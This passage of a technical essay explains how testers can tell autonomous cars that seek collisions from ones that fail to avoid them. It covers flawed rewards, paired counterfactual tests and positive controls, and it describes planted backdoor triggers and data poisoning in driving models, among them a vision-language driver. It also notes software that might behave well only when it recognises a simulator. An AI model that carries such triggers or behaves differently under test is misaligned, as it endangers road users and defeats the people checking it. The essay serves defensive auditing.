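Newer rewards do little better on the indifference test. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains simulated road users with +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision, and lets them continue after crashing. A road user that crashes once and then reaches the goal scores +0.25, which is more than it would get by standing still. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these terms, setting off scores better than staying parked unless the chance of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist exceeds 62.5%. This calculation overstates the problem, because the reward has other terms and the method is also designed to control risk in other ways.

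Many developers now fine-tune their models on a benchmark score. A common choice comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades four-second plans against recorded drives. According to the description in *FlowR2A* (2026), the original version is:

score = collision item × road item × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each item lies between 0 and 1. The collision item is 0 if the car is at fault for hitting another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Like NVIDIA's simulator score, it excludes crashes where another vehicle rear-ends the car.

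A car that stands still in a safe place scores 7/12, or 0.58, because it gets no marks for progress and full marks for everything else. A perfect drive scores 1, and an at-fault crash with another road user scores 0. An otherwise perfect drive therefore has a higher expected score than standing still as long as its chance of such a crash over four seconds is below 5/12, or about 42%. This does not predict how often a car trained on the score would crash, because the car can usually drive more slowly instead of stopping. But the score still makes far too much risk worth taking.

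Developers can make the score even more lenient by changing its weights. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes a driving model fine-tuned partly on this score. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's training used weights of 6, 4 and 2 instead of 5, 5 and 2. This change raises the break-even probability to 50%, ignoring an extra reward for staying close to the recorded path.

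Zhu and colleagues audited the NAVSIM score differently. They built 42 pairs of plans that matched on everything the score measures, except that one plan in each pair drove against the direction of its lane, for 8.8 metres on average. The scores differed by about 0.00002, because the original version of the score gives driving direction no weight. After fine-tuning on the score, two models scored better but complied less with driving direction, while another improved on both. An auditor could use the same method for collisions, with pairs of plans that differ only in whether the car gets hit from behind.

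A broader check measures how closely the reward's ranking of many trips agrees with a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) tested this measure with 11 practitioners and found that access to it raised the success rate in choosing a good reward by 41%. However, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, found the measure reliable only above a certain number of human comparisons, and its own experiments had probably collected too few.

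### Sign errors and how to catch them

Sign errors are easy to make because reinforcement learning maximises rewards, while path planners usually minimise costs, and a cost is a reward with the opposite sign. If someone copies a collision cost into a reward function and forgets the minus sign, the function will reward collisions.

The best-documented case comes from language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a model to write text that human labellers would rate highly. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for text they would rate poorly. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped a second term in a way that kept the text fluent. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing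 else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

The fluency is the worrying part for driving because it could hide the bug. If a bug flipped a car's whole reward, the car would avoid its destination and leave the road, and anyone would see that something was wrong. If it flipped only the collision term, the car would still learn from the other terms to drive smoothly and keep to its lane, and it would do so until it had a chance to hit something.

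Unit tests, which are small automatic checks that run whenever the code changes, should catch most such errors. The developer takes a recorded crash, makes a copy in which the car stops just short of the impact, and checks that the crash scores lower. The tests should cover each type of road user, because each may have its own weight, and the awkward cases above, such as the blocked road and the second impact. The developer should also confirm that the tests reject a copy of the code with the sign flipped on purpose. This copy is a positive control, meaning a system known to have the fault.

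The tests should also cover how training uses the reward. *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, for example, generates eight plans for each scene and pushes the model towards those that score above the group's average. The tests should confirm that a plan that crashes scores below average when the other seven are good. If all eight crash, some may still score above average, and training will reinforce them. This is normal for the method, but the developer should know how often it happens.

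Many training methods include a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come, and a tester can also run this network on the last few seconds of recorded crashes. If the crash penalty has the correct sign, the estimate should fall as the impact gets closer. In the invented example, it would drop towards −90, or climb towards +90 if the sign were flipped. A falling estimate doesn't show that the penalty is large enough, since the estimate also falls if a crash merely ends the trip. Some methods, including the one in *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, train no such network.

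Developers can also train the model with and without the collision term and compare the results. When NVIDIA did this for *Alpamayo-R1*, adding the safety reward lowered the rate of close encounters, as it should if the reward has the correct sign. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller halt a training run that is going wrong. Stopping training automatically when simulated collisions start to rise would serve much the same purpose for driving software.

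### When nobody has written a reward

If a model is trained only to imitate people, its training objective has no collision term to inspect. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys what developers do after this first stage. They may train the model to copy a stronger one, show it pairs of plans with the better one marked, fine-tune it on a reward, or leave it unchanged and have a separate scorer pick the best of its plans. Any of these methods can introduce a preference for or against collisions. A sign error in the scorer would be especially dangerous, because it would make the car pick its worst plan without any change to the model.

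In the human driving data, the auditor should find every recording in which the driver hits or nearly hits something, and check whether the developer removed it or trained on it. Filters meant for other purposes may remove some of these recordings. For one of its data sources, *Qwen-Drive-1.0* discards recordings with accelerations above 9.8 metres per second squared, which would probably remove violent collisions but not gentle ones. A few accidental collisions among millions of examples are unlikely to matter much. The auditor should look more closely at any cluster from one driver, place or supplier, since it could be a sign of deliberate poisoning.

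Human driving can also cancel a written penalty. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version of the NAVSIM score, which ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This is reasonable because people sometimes cross into the opposite lane to get round an obstacle, and labels can be wrong. But the rule also covers at-fault collisions, so if the recording shows the human colliding, even because of a labelling error, a model that collides there loses no points under the collision item. The auditor can list these scenes by running the human drives through the scorer.

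The auditor should do a similar count for preference labels, using the pairs in which one plan collides and the other does not. Almost none of these labels should favour the collision. Suppose 40 out of 2,000 do. If they are spread evenly across labellers and situations, they are probably mistakes, but if 35 come from one labeller or involve cyclists, training may bias the model towards those collisions. Honest mistakes can also cluster. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), a study of language models, treats the chance of a reversed label as depending on the example, partly because long answers are harder to compare. The auditor should therefore watch the clips before concluding anything about the labeller.

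Some developers use human scores directly as a reward, which can leave gaps. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rating system that checks a planned path only at three and five seconds, so the path can wander in between without losing points. The paper's training reward therefore checks the path every second. If the developer trains a separate model to predict human ratings, there is no formula to read. Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate such a learned reward fully without already knowing the right one, but their tests can partly check it, because anyone can feed the model a crash and a near miss and compare the scores.

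### What a clean objective leaves open

If an objective passes all these checks, an accidental preference for collisions is much less likely. But the checks don't show what the network learned, as with the CoinRun program that ignored its coin. The same network can also behave very differently depending on the software around it. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen-Drive in 288 simulated scenes before and after fine-tuning. With a controller that smoothed out the planned paths, fine-tuning cut the number of times the car left the road from 66 to 27. When the simulator moved the car exactly along the planned paths, fine-tuning raised the number from 26 to 111.

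The audit also does not cover anything outside the objective, such as a malicious instruction in the ordinary code or a planted trigger. It applies only to the reward and data that the developer hands over, so the auditor needs training logs showing that the network in the car was trained with them.

A training objective that rewards reckless driving doesn't prove that the finished car drives recklessly, because a separate layer may reject the model's dangerous plans. A reward for crashing is more serious, and the developer should retrain the model even if that layer has stopped every collision so far.

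## Tests that tell a car that seeks collisions from one that fails to avoid them

After the training objective has passed its checks, testers still need to examine how the finished car behaves. A car that fails to avoid collisions can crash as often as one that seeks them, but most of its crashes happen where avoiding them is hard, for example when somebody steps out late on a wet night. A car that seeks collisions crashes when it has the opportunity, even if the crash is easy to avoid, like the car that would hit the van despite a long gap. A tester can tell the two apart by varying difficulty and opportunity independently.

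The procedure below is a proposal based on that idea, not an existing standard, although researchers have used most of its parts for other purposes. The tester chooses scenes where a collision is avoidable, makes a matching version of each in which the collision cannot happen, records whether the car moves towards or away from the collision, and compares the result with a careful driver's.

### Choosing scenes with a way out

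Every scene has to leave the car a safe option, because an unavoidable crash can't show whether the car was seeking a collision. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) describe a way to check this in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*. They tested a simple planner at simulated intersections. Whenever it crashed, they rewound the simulation by two seconds, a figure based on human reaction times, and tried 100 other settings of the same planner. If none of them prevented the crash, they handed control to a separate policy that always picked the action with the lowest estimated collision risk.

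They counted a crash as unavoidable if neither method prevented it. With varied traffic, 15,000 runs of one intersection scene produced 153 crashes, of which 15 were unavoidable. In another scene, 80 of 235 crashes were unavoidable. A better backup driver might have prevented some of the crashes counted as unavoidable, and the simulated cars never exceeded 2 metres per second, so the proportions are weak evidence about real roads. Wrongly labelling a crash unavoidable does little harm in choosing scenes, since the tester only loses a usable one.

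Another method counts the car's escape routes. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021) lay a half-metre grid over the road and work out which positions the car could reach at each time step. They remove positions that are off the road or inside another vehicle, then count the remaining paths. They also measure how much steering and braking those paths need, and how precise the driver would have to be. They tried this on 208 crashes they had produced by making nearby vehicles close in on the car. Their results suggest that an ideal system could have avoided more than 90% of such crashes by acting about two seconds beforehand.

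These measurements let the tester rank scenes by difficulty. In the easiest scenes, the car can avoid the collision by doing nothing. In the hardest, only a few paths are safe and the car must swerve immediately. The count of safe paths is less reliable in dense traffic, because it assumes that the other vehicles would follow the same paths whatever the car did. The tester must also check that the car could perceive the danger in time, because the simulator's data can include a child behind a parked van whom the car's cameras cannot see.

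### Making the pairs

For each scene, the tester builds a second version that differs only in whether the car could reach the person or vehicle it might hit, then checks whether the car's decision changes. This is called a counterfactual test.

Suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h along an empty street, and a pedestrian is standing on the pavement 1.5 metres from the lane. One version of the test has nothing between them, and the other has a low crash barrier. In both, the pedestrian is equally visible and the car can pass safely without changing speed or direction.

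The tester measures how close the car's planned path comes to the pedestrian with the barrier and without it, then subtracts one distance from the other. A careful driver would probably leave a little more room when there is no barrier. A car that has failed to notice the pedestrian drives the same way in both versions, and so does a reckless car, because it gains nothing by going closer. A collision-seeking car passes closer when there is no barrier, since only then can it hit anyone. The planned path is more informative than the outcome, because a car can steer at somebody and miss. When the pedestrian is crossing, the tester instead checks whether the car changes its speed so that both reach the same place at the same time.

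The tester should use several kinds of pair, because a car might keep its distance from barriers for reasons unrelated to pedestrians. Some pairs could put the person out of reach on a raised walkway, and others could have them clear the junction a few seconds earlier. Half the scenes should also be mirror images of the other half. A car with a steering fault will drift to the same side every time, whereas a collision-seeking car will drift towards the person on whichever side they stand.

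A single clip of a crash can be very misleading. In one crash that Nishiyama and colleagues examined, the planner braked behind a car that had stopped on a bend, then accelerated into it, which looks deliberate. The researchers traced the crash to the planner reacting only to vehicles inside a fan-shaped area in front of it that was too narrow. Widening that area should have prevented the crash. In a paired test, a planner with this fault would fail to react to a pedestrian outside the area whether or not there was a barrier.

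### A careful driver for comparison

In some scenes, every driver moves towards a hazard. For example, anyone who overtakes a parked lorry moves closer to oncoming traffic. The tester therefore needs to run a careful reference driver through the same pairs and compare the tested car with it.

The risk-minimising policy from the intersection experiments could fill this role, as could the attentive human model that Waymo uses in its collision avoidance tests. Waymo says it is hard to establish a real-world crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. This is less of a problem in simulation, where the tester can run the model through as many scenes as necessary.

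The reference driver should get the same information as the tested car. If it is given the exact position of every pedestrian while the tested car has to find them with its cameras, the comparison will mix up failures to detect pedestrians with attempts to hit them.

### Positive controls

If the test finds nothing, either the car does not seek collisions or the test failed to detect that it does. To help tell these apart, the tester can use a positive control, which is a simulated policy known to seek collisions. The tester runs it through the same scenes and measures how often the test detects it.

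Policies that seek collisions already exist in research, because simulated road users that try to cause crashes are useful for testing other cars. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* describes a vehicle that earned more reward as the gap to the car behind it shrank. An earlier study using the same testing framework exposed more than 11,000 collisions. As a positive control, the tester would replace the tested car's policy with one that seeks collisions, in simulation only.

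A control that tries to hit everyone it detects is too easy to catch, so the tester also needs controls that seek a collision only occasionally, only with cyclists, or only by braking in front of vehicles that are following closely. A clumsy control is also useful, such as the reference driver with delayed brakes and errors in its distance measurements. A good test flags the seeking controls and clears the clumsy one. Analysts should not know which system produced which data until they have reached their conclusions.

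### An example with invented counts

In this example, the tester runs 500 easy pairs, in which the car can avoid the pedestrian without braking or steering, and 500 hard scenes, in which it has to react within a second. The middle column counts collisions in the versions of the easy pairs where the pedestrian is within reach. All the counts are invented.

| System | Moved towards the pedestrian (500 easy pairs) | Collisions (500 easy scenes) | Collisions (500 hard scenes) |
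|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reference | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Tested car | 14 | 1 | 61 |
| Control that always seeks collisions | 484 | 460 | 472 |
| Control that seeks one in every 20 opportunities | 36 | 24 | 33 |

The tested car drove poorly, with 62 collisions compared with the reference's nine. But 61 of them were in hard scenes, and it moved towards the pedestrian about as often as the reference did. The occasional seeker's 24 collisions in easy scenes reveal that it seeks them, though it would look safer than the tested car if only totals were compared, because it had 57 collisions overall. The tested car's one collision in an easy scene should still be replayed separately.

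The tester also needs a threshold for flagging a car. Suppose that, over many runs, small wobbles in the reference's steering move it towards the pedestrian in an average of 12 out of 500 pairs. A car with the same tendency would reach 22 by chance less than one time in 100, so the tester could flag any car that reaches 22. The occasional seeker averages about 36, and the test would catch it about 99 times in 100.

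A control that seeks one collision in every 100 opportunities would average only 17, and the test would catch it about one time in eight. With 5,000 pairs and an equally strict alarm, the test would catch it about 95% of the time. A tester who ran 500 pairs without an alarm could therefore say that the car almost certainly does not seek collisions as often as one time in 20, but could say very little about whether it does so one time in 100. This is why a test report should include the results for the weaker controls.

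An alarm shows the tester which scenes to replay with one detail changed at a time. It does not prove that the car seeks collisions, because an odd fault in the car's perception might, for instance, make it steer towards people wearing a certain colour.

### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Handmade scenes contain only the dangers somebody thought of. Adversarial scenario search finds others automatically. The tester rewards simulated road users when the tested car crashes, so they learn by trial and error to create the situations it handles worst.

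Crashes are rare, so a system learning to cause them gets very little feedback. In one experiment in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) let a neural network control the eight vehicles closest to the tested car. The network earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it made no progress. The researchers then removed every moment when a crash was not close to happening, which was 99.3% of the data, and the network began to learn. In one of the crashes it produced, three vehicles worked together to box the car in.

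That crash shows that the car could not cope with an ambush by three vehicles, but not whether the car was seeking a collision. A careful human might have crashed too. Testers need to separate the crashes that the car caused from those that the traffic forced on it before they can use the results of a search. Researchers have done this in at least three ways.

### Crashes caused and crashes forced

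One approach is to reward the attacking vehicle only when the tested car is to blame, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) did in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They assigned blame according to common sense and traffic law. For instance, the car behind is responsible for a rear-end collision, and a car changing lanes is responsible if it hits someone in the lane it is entering. The attacker earned a full point if the tested car was to blame and didn't try to avoid the crash, and half a point if the tested car was to blame but did try. The attacker lost points if another vehicle was to blame.

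The researchers ran a million simulated motorway drives with ten other cars. Without the attacker, the tested car was to blame for 51 crashes, all of which it tried to avoid. With the attacker, it was to blame for 821 crashes that it did not try to avoid.

A car may make no attempt to avoid a crash for a more ordinary reason than seeking one. The researchers describe a case in which a car could either be hit from behind or hit the vehicle in front, and it hit the vehicle in front. Its training had penalised both kinds of crash equally, so it had not learned to favour the one that would be someone else's fault. Checking whether the car was at fault is therefore a poor substitute for the paired test.

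Rules about blame also have the same gap as NVIDIA's simulator score. Under these rules, the attacker loses points if the tested car brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind, so the search would learn to avoid the situations that a tester needs to see.

*Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) uses a scoring system instead of rules about blame. Its attackers gain 10 points whenever the tested car has a collision, but lose 10.5 for changing lanes or for accelerating or braking too hard. This makes them drive mildly, so any crash that remains is probably the tested car's doing. On a simulated motorway, two attackers caused crashes in 76% of runs against one planner, but in 2.3% against a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

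This reward is better for finding collision-seeking, because it would probably count a crash that the tested car caused by braking for no reason. But it bans all lane changes, which are common in ordinary driving, so the test might miss a car that seeks collisions only with vehicles that pull in ahead of it.

In their main method, Feng and colleagues weight each crash by how likely its circumstances would be in real traffic, and they do not assign blame. If a sudden cut-in happens once in 10,000 situations on real roads but once in 10 in the test, each crash that follows from it counts as one thousandth of a crash. They add up the weighted crashes and divide by the number of tests to estimate the car's crash rate in normal traffic.

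In ordinary simulated traffic, the tested car crashed about once in six million runs of 400 metres each. To estimate that rate to within about 30%, the researchers needed about 30 crashes, which required 190 million runs. With adversarial traffic and weighting, they needed only 91,000 runs.

The weights could also help to find a collision-seeking car, although the researchers did not use them for this. A crash has a tiny weight if it follows several unlikely manoeuvres by other vehicles, and a weight of about 1 if the other vehicles did nothing unusual. One crash with a weight of about 1 among 91,000 tests would raise the estimated crash rate roughly 70-fold. Testers could find the least provoked crashes by sorting them from highest weight to lowest.

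Another idea is to train the traffic to crowd the car without hitting it. In *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024) rewarded a leading vehicle for letting the gap behind it shrink, but penalised it for a collision. They used this vehicle to compare two versions of a car-following program, one of which kept a larger minimum distance. The vehicle learned to brake harder in front of the more cautious version, and neither version crashed in the test runs. Scenes like these would suit the paired test well, because a car could easily cause a collision in them, but ordinary cars have been able to avoid one.

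A tester could also reverse the search by training the other road users to stay out of the way. A car that fails to avoid collisions should then have fewer of them, because the scenes become easier. A car that seeks collisions would have to chase its targets, which would show in its path. None of the studies above tried this.

More recent research has used these methods for other purposes. Judging by its title, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which cites the dense-learning paper, aims to make cars more robust in rare situations. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker used displays to divert a car to a chosen destination and did not need it to crash. Neither study is designed to find out whether the tested car itself seeks collisions.

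### What spoils the result

A simulator can miss a collision. In *ICSFuzz*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for crashes that the CARLA simulator failed to report. They took crashes that it did report and slightly changed the speed, angle and distance. In 36 hours they found 473 unreported collisions of ten types, and the developers confirmed them. In one, the corner of a car struck the back wheel of a bicycle and knocked it over, but the simulator reported no contact, even though it did report an almost identical crash.

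This could seriously distort a paired test, because a car that clips cyclists will appear to have a clean record if the simulator misses glancing blows to bicycles. Training in the same simulator could make the problem worse, because the car would lose no points for these collisions. Fu and colleagues use a second check that reports a collision when the boxes the simulator draws around objects overlap enough. The boxes only approximate the objects' shapes, so a person should watch the clips where the two checks disagree. The positive control also helps, because if it drives at a cyclist 500 times and the simulator reports only 300 collisions, the tester has reason to check the simulator before testing anything else.

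Unrealistic scenes are another problem. Nishiyama and colleagues found a group of crashes in which a simulated vehicle had left its route and driven straight at the tested car. Their check removed these crashes because they were all unavoidable. Other oddities are harder to spot, such as a pedestrian who slides instead of walking. This may confuse the car's perception, and the car's reaction could look like a move towards the pedestrian. If a strange scene raises an alarm, the tester should try to reproduce the alarm in a scene based on a real recording. Software could also behave well because it recognises the simulator, and making the other road users more realistic would not prevent this.

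A single score can also hide the behaviour. In *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020) applied three existing sets of scoring rules to 474 driving programs written by students. Two of the three pairs of rankings agreed only moderately, so a program could do well under one set of rules and badly under another. Crash counts also treat all crashes as equal. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo has had to report to the US regulator changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A few deliberate collisions would be hard to spot in a count that includes so many light bumps.

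### Simulator, track and road

Most of the paired test should be done in a simulator, the only place where a tester can run thousands of pairs, change exactly one fact between the two runs in each pair, and let a positive control hit simulated people. But simulated cameras, tyres and brakes differ from real ones.

Tests on a closed track use the car's real sensors and brakes, with soft dummies in place of people. But at five minutes per run, 500 pairs would take 83 hours, and the weather might change between the two runs in a pair. A sensible compromise is to repeat a sample of the simulated pairs on the track. If the car leaves 40 centimetres more room for a pedestrian in the simulator but no extra room on the track, the tester should not rely on the simulator for that kind of scene.

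Tests can also combine a real car with simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues ran a real Lincoln with open-source driving software on two empty test tracks while a computer supplied virtual traffic. They estimated its crash rate after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. Michigan Engineering (2023), the university department behind the study, emphasises that this makes testing much cheaper. The paired test could use this method to check whether a real car steers at something, without causing a real collision. Virtual traffic is a weaker test of the car's sensors, though, so some runs with dummies are still necessary.

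Nobody can ethically create an opportunity for a collision on public roads, but ordinary traffic is full of them, and an operator's recordings contain millions. An analyst could compare how the car passes pedestrians behind railings with how it passes pedestrians at an open kerb. These are not true pairs, because streets with railings also tend to be busier, and the analyst would have to allow for such differences. The advantage of road data is the number of cases, all with real people and real sensors.

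### What a clean record proves

A car that has never deliberately caused a collision might still do so tomorrow. How much reassurance a clean record gives depends on its length, and the calculation is short. Suppose the chance of a deliberate collision is *p* in each mile. The chance of getting through one mile without one is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through *n* miles is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

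The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so any higher rate would probably have produced a collision already. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = 2.996, which is where the rule of 3/*n* comes from. The formula works for tests as well as miles, so a car with no collisions in 500 easy scenes has a 95% limit of 0.6% per scene. With one collision, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

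Rarer events take a longer driving record to measure. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) gives averages of one crash per 480,000 miles and one fatal crash per 96.2 million miles. A developer would need about 1.4 million miles without a crash to show that a car's crash rate is below average, or 289 million miles without a fatal crash to show the same for its fatal crash rate.

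The best-known calculation of this type is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles without a death. That seemed out of reach at the time, since 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than 12 years. Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill cite a much larger figure, 8.8 billion miles, as the distance needed to show that a car outperforms human drivers. But the same arithmetic gives that figure for a different task, measuring a death rate to within 20%. This takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

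Waymo reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million at the end of March. The June total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it does not settle their question, because the calculation requires a record with no deaths and Waymo's published rates group deaths with serious injuries. Those rates imply about three crashes involving death or serious injury by March, regardless of fault, whereas human drivers would have had about 50.

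There is no known case of a deliberate collision. That put an upper limit on their rate of one per 67 million miles after 200 million miles of driving, and one per 90 million after 270 million. At the pace of spring 2026, Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year, so a clean record is still compatible with a true rate of about two deliberate collisions a year.

Even this limit depends on two assumptions. The first is that the miles are independent trials. The formula multiplies the chances for each mile, which is valid only if one mile's outcome does not affect the next. Replaying the same scene 3,000 times with software that always makes the same choice amounts to one trial. Waymo's routes and surroundings vary far more than that, but cars with the same software would share any planted trigger. If the trigger were a certain date, none of the miles driven before it would include a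 deliberate collision.

The second assumption is that past miles represent future ones. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo says the cities in its data have no significant snow. It adjusts the human driving figures it uses for comparison to account for the areas where its cars drive most, which makes the comparison fairer but does not extend the results to other places.

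Paired tests and road miles make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A car that sought a collision at one opportunity in every 100 would usually go undetected in 500 pairs. But if it passed ten people or vehicles that it could hit in every mile on the road, it would crash about every ten miles, and the problem would be obvious within hours. Paired tests are most valuable before a new software version has driven on public roads, when it has no road record and a mistake in the training objective could affect every car in the fleet.

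## Searching for collisions that occur only under a planted condition

A car with a planted trigger can pass all the tests described so far. It drives like any other car until the trigger condition appears, so its paired tests and road record both look normal.

Road miles count as evidence only if the condition sometimes arises by chance. Suppose it does so once in a billion miles on average. The chance of meeting it at least once in *n* miles is then

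1 − e^(−*n*/1,000,000,000)

By this calculation, a fleet with 100 million clean miles had only a 9.5% chance of ever meeting the condition. For Waymo's 270 million miles, the chance is 24%. Reaching 95% would take about three billion miles, or 15 years at Waymo's recent pace, and the company would replace the software many times during those years.

The natural rate is also a poor measure of the danger, because whoever planted the trigger can create the condition on purpose. An odd manoeuvre by two nearby cars might happen by chance only once in a billion miles, which would make the trigger hard to find, but two drivers who knew about it could perform it whenever they chose.

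### What researchers have trained driving software to do

The evidence that a planted trigger could cause a crash comes from simulations, laboratory robots and research models, not from public roads.

In *Stop-and-Go*, an early study, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) simulated a ring road where one automated car smoothed out traffic jams. They planted a trigger that made the car accelerate into the vehicle in front, and called this an insurance attack because the driver in front could set off the crash and then blame the car behind. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the movements of two nearby vehicles as a trigger to make a simulated car turn or brake suddenly.

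Systems that work from camera images are vulnerable too. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, an ordinary object such as a red balloon makes a driving model accelerate suddenly. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) studied a video world model, which predicts the next few frames of camera footage so that a planner can choose a path. Their altered model predicted an empty road when an oncoming delivery rider in yellow appeared.

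Triggers can be planted even in simple software. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted them in cruise control that runs on a short formula instead of a neural network. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger in networks that contain many smaller subnetworks and switch between them, for example to a slower and more accurate one in a storm. The trigger worked only while a chosen subnetwork was active.

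| Study | System | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Learned controller in simulated traffic | Reward at most 1% below a clean controller's | Hit the car in front in 20 of 20 runs |
| Chen and colleagues | Learned driving policy in a simulator, easiest roads | Completed every trip | Failed 90–100% of trips when the planted action was a left turn |
| Shuai and colleagues | Video world model and planner, recorded street scenes | Path error slightly below a clean model's | Lost the rider and planned to drive on in 86.2% of scenes |
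| Burbano and colleagues | Cruise control on laboratory robots | No crashes | Crashed in 50–100% of runs |
| Oygenblik and colleagues | Traffic-sign classifiers | Named 94–96% of signs correctly | Gave the attacker's answer for 75–99.6% of signs |

The last column mixes different kinds of result. Wang and colleagues and the cruise-control study counted crashes, while Chen and colleagues counted trips on which the car failed to arrive safely. Shuai and colleagues counted dangerous plans and did not measure collisions. Their clean model made the same double error in 12.5% of the scenes, so the trigger was responsible for most, but not all, of the 86.2%.

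The claims made for VillainNet go beyond its experiments. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* says the method gives attackers control of the targeted vehicle, and describes a scenario in which they threaten to crash a taxi with its passengers inside. But the paper tests only image classifiers, some on traffic signs and some on a general set of small photographs. It does not test a driving system, even in simulation. A misread sign can be dangerous, but what the car does next depends on its planner and its other sensors.

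Planting a trigger sometimes makes normal driving worse, which testers would notice if they had a clean version for comparison. With one of the training methods that Chen and colleagues tried, a clean car completed every trip on the hardest roads, while the car with the planted trigger failed 37% of them even when the trigger was absent. On the same roads, a car trained purely by imitation failed 31% of trips with the trigger and 35% without it, so it had barely learned the planted behaviour.

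The planner in BadDreamer had not been tampered with, and it would have avoided the rider if the prediction had included one. By the narrow definition, this car is not collision-seeking, although the person who planted the trigger may well be. A tester who checked only whether the planner prefers collisions would find nothing wrong, so the tester has to examine perception and prediction as well.

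### Tracing data and models to their origin

A search for triggers should start with a list of everything the developer took from somebody else. The list should record who collected and labelled each dataset, where each ready-made model came from, and who could change the files. It should also include a hash of every file, which is a short code that is computed from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them.

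Tampering with a small share of the training data can be enough. Shuai and colleagues altered about 5% of the training clips. When they altered half as many, the model still lost the rider and planned to drive on in 70% of scenes.

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) sum up TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on planted triggers that began in 2020. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and outside models it uses. The list still helps the tester decide where to look hardest. If one contractor labelled all the night-time cyclists and nobody else reviewed the labels, the tester should start with those clips.

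Hashes and software signatures can reveal changes made to a file after the developer receives it, but they don't protect against a trigger that was already there.

### Looking for odd examples and odd activity

The tester then looks for training examples that don't belong. Besides checking the recordings for suspicious clusters, as in the audit of the training objective, the tester can run each example through the trained network and record its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes before its answer. If the network processes triggered examples differently from normal ones, their activations may form two separate groups.

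This can work well for image classifiers when the attacker has altered a lot of data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a defence score of 0.97 when 5% of the training images were poisoned, on a scale where 1 is perfect and doing nothing scores 0.5. At 0.1%, the score was 0.70 for a version that analyses many inputs together and 0.63 for one that judges each input as it arrives.

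The results for driving are worse. Wang and colleagues tried two established methods on their ring-road controller, using 80,000 normal examples and 800 triggered ones. Neither spectral signatures, which flags statistical outliers, nor activation clustering, which splits the activations into two groups, could pick out the triggered examples. A score for how neatly the data formed two clusters was 0.75 with the poisoned data and 0.74 with the normal data.

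This is probably because a trigger in a photograph is often a visible addition, such as a coloured square, whereas this one consisted of ordinary speeds and distances. The test also favoured the defence because the researchers already had the triggered examples. A real tester would have to find them among all the others.

Chen and colleagues tested two defences that act during training. The first smooths the recorded paths of other vehicles. When the planted action was sudden braking, smoothing cut the failure rate with the trigger present from 100% to between 21% and 31%, which on the medium roads was about the same as a clean car's. The car still failed every time when the planted action was a left turn. The second defence limits how much any unusual example can influence training and adds random noise. It made no difference to the failure rate for either action.

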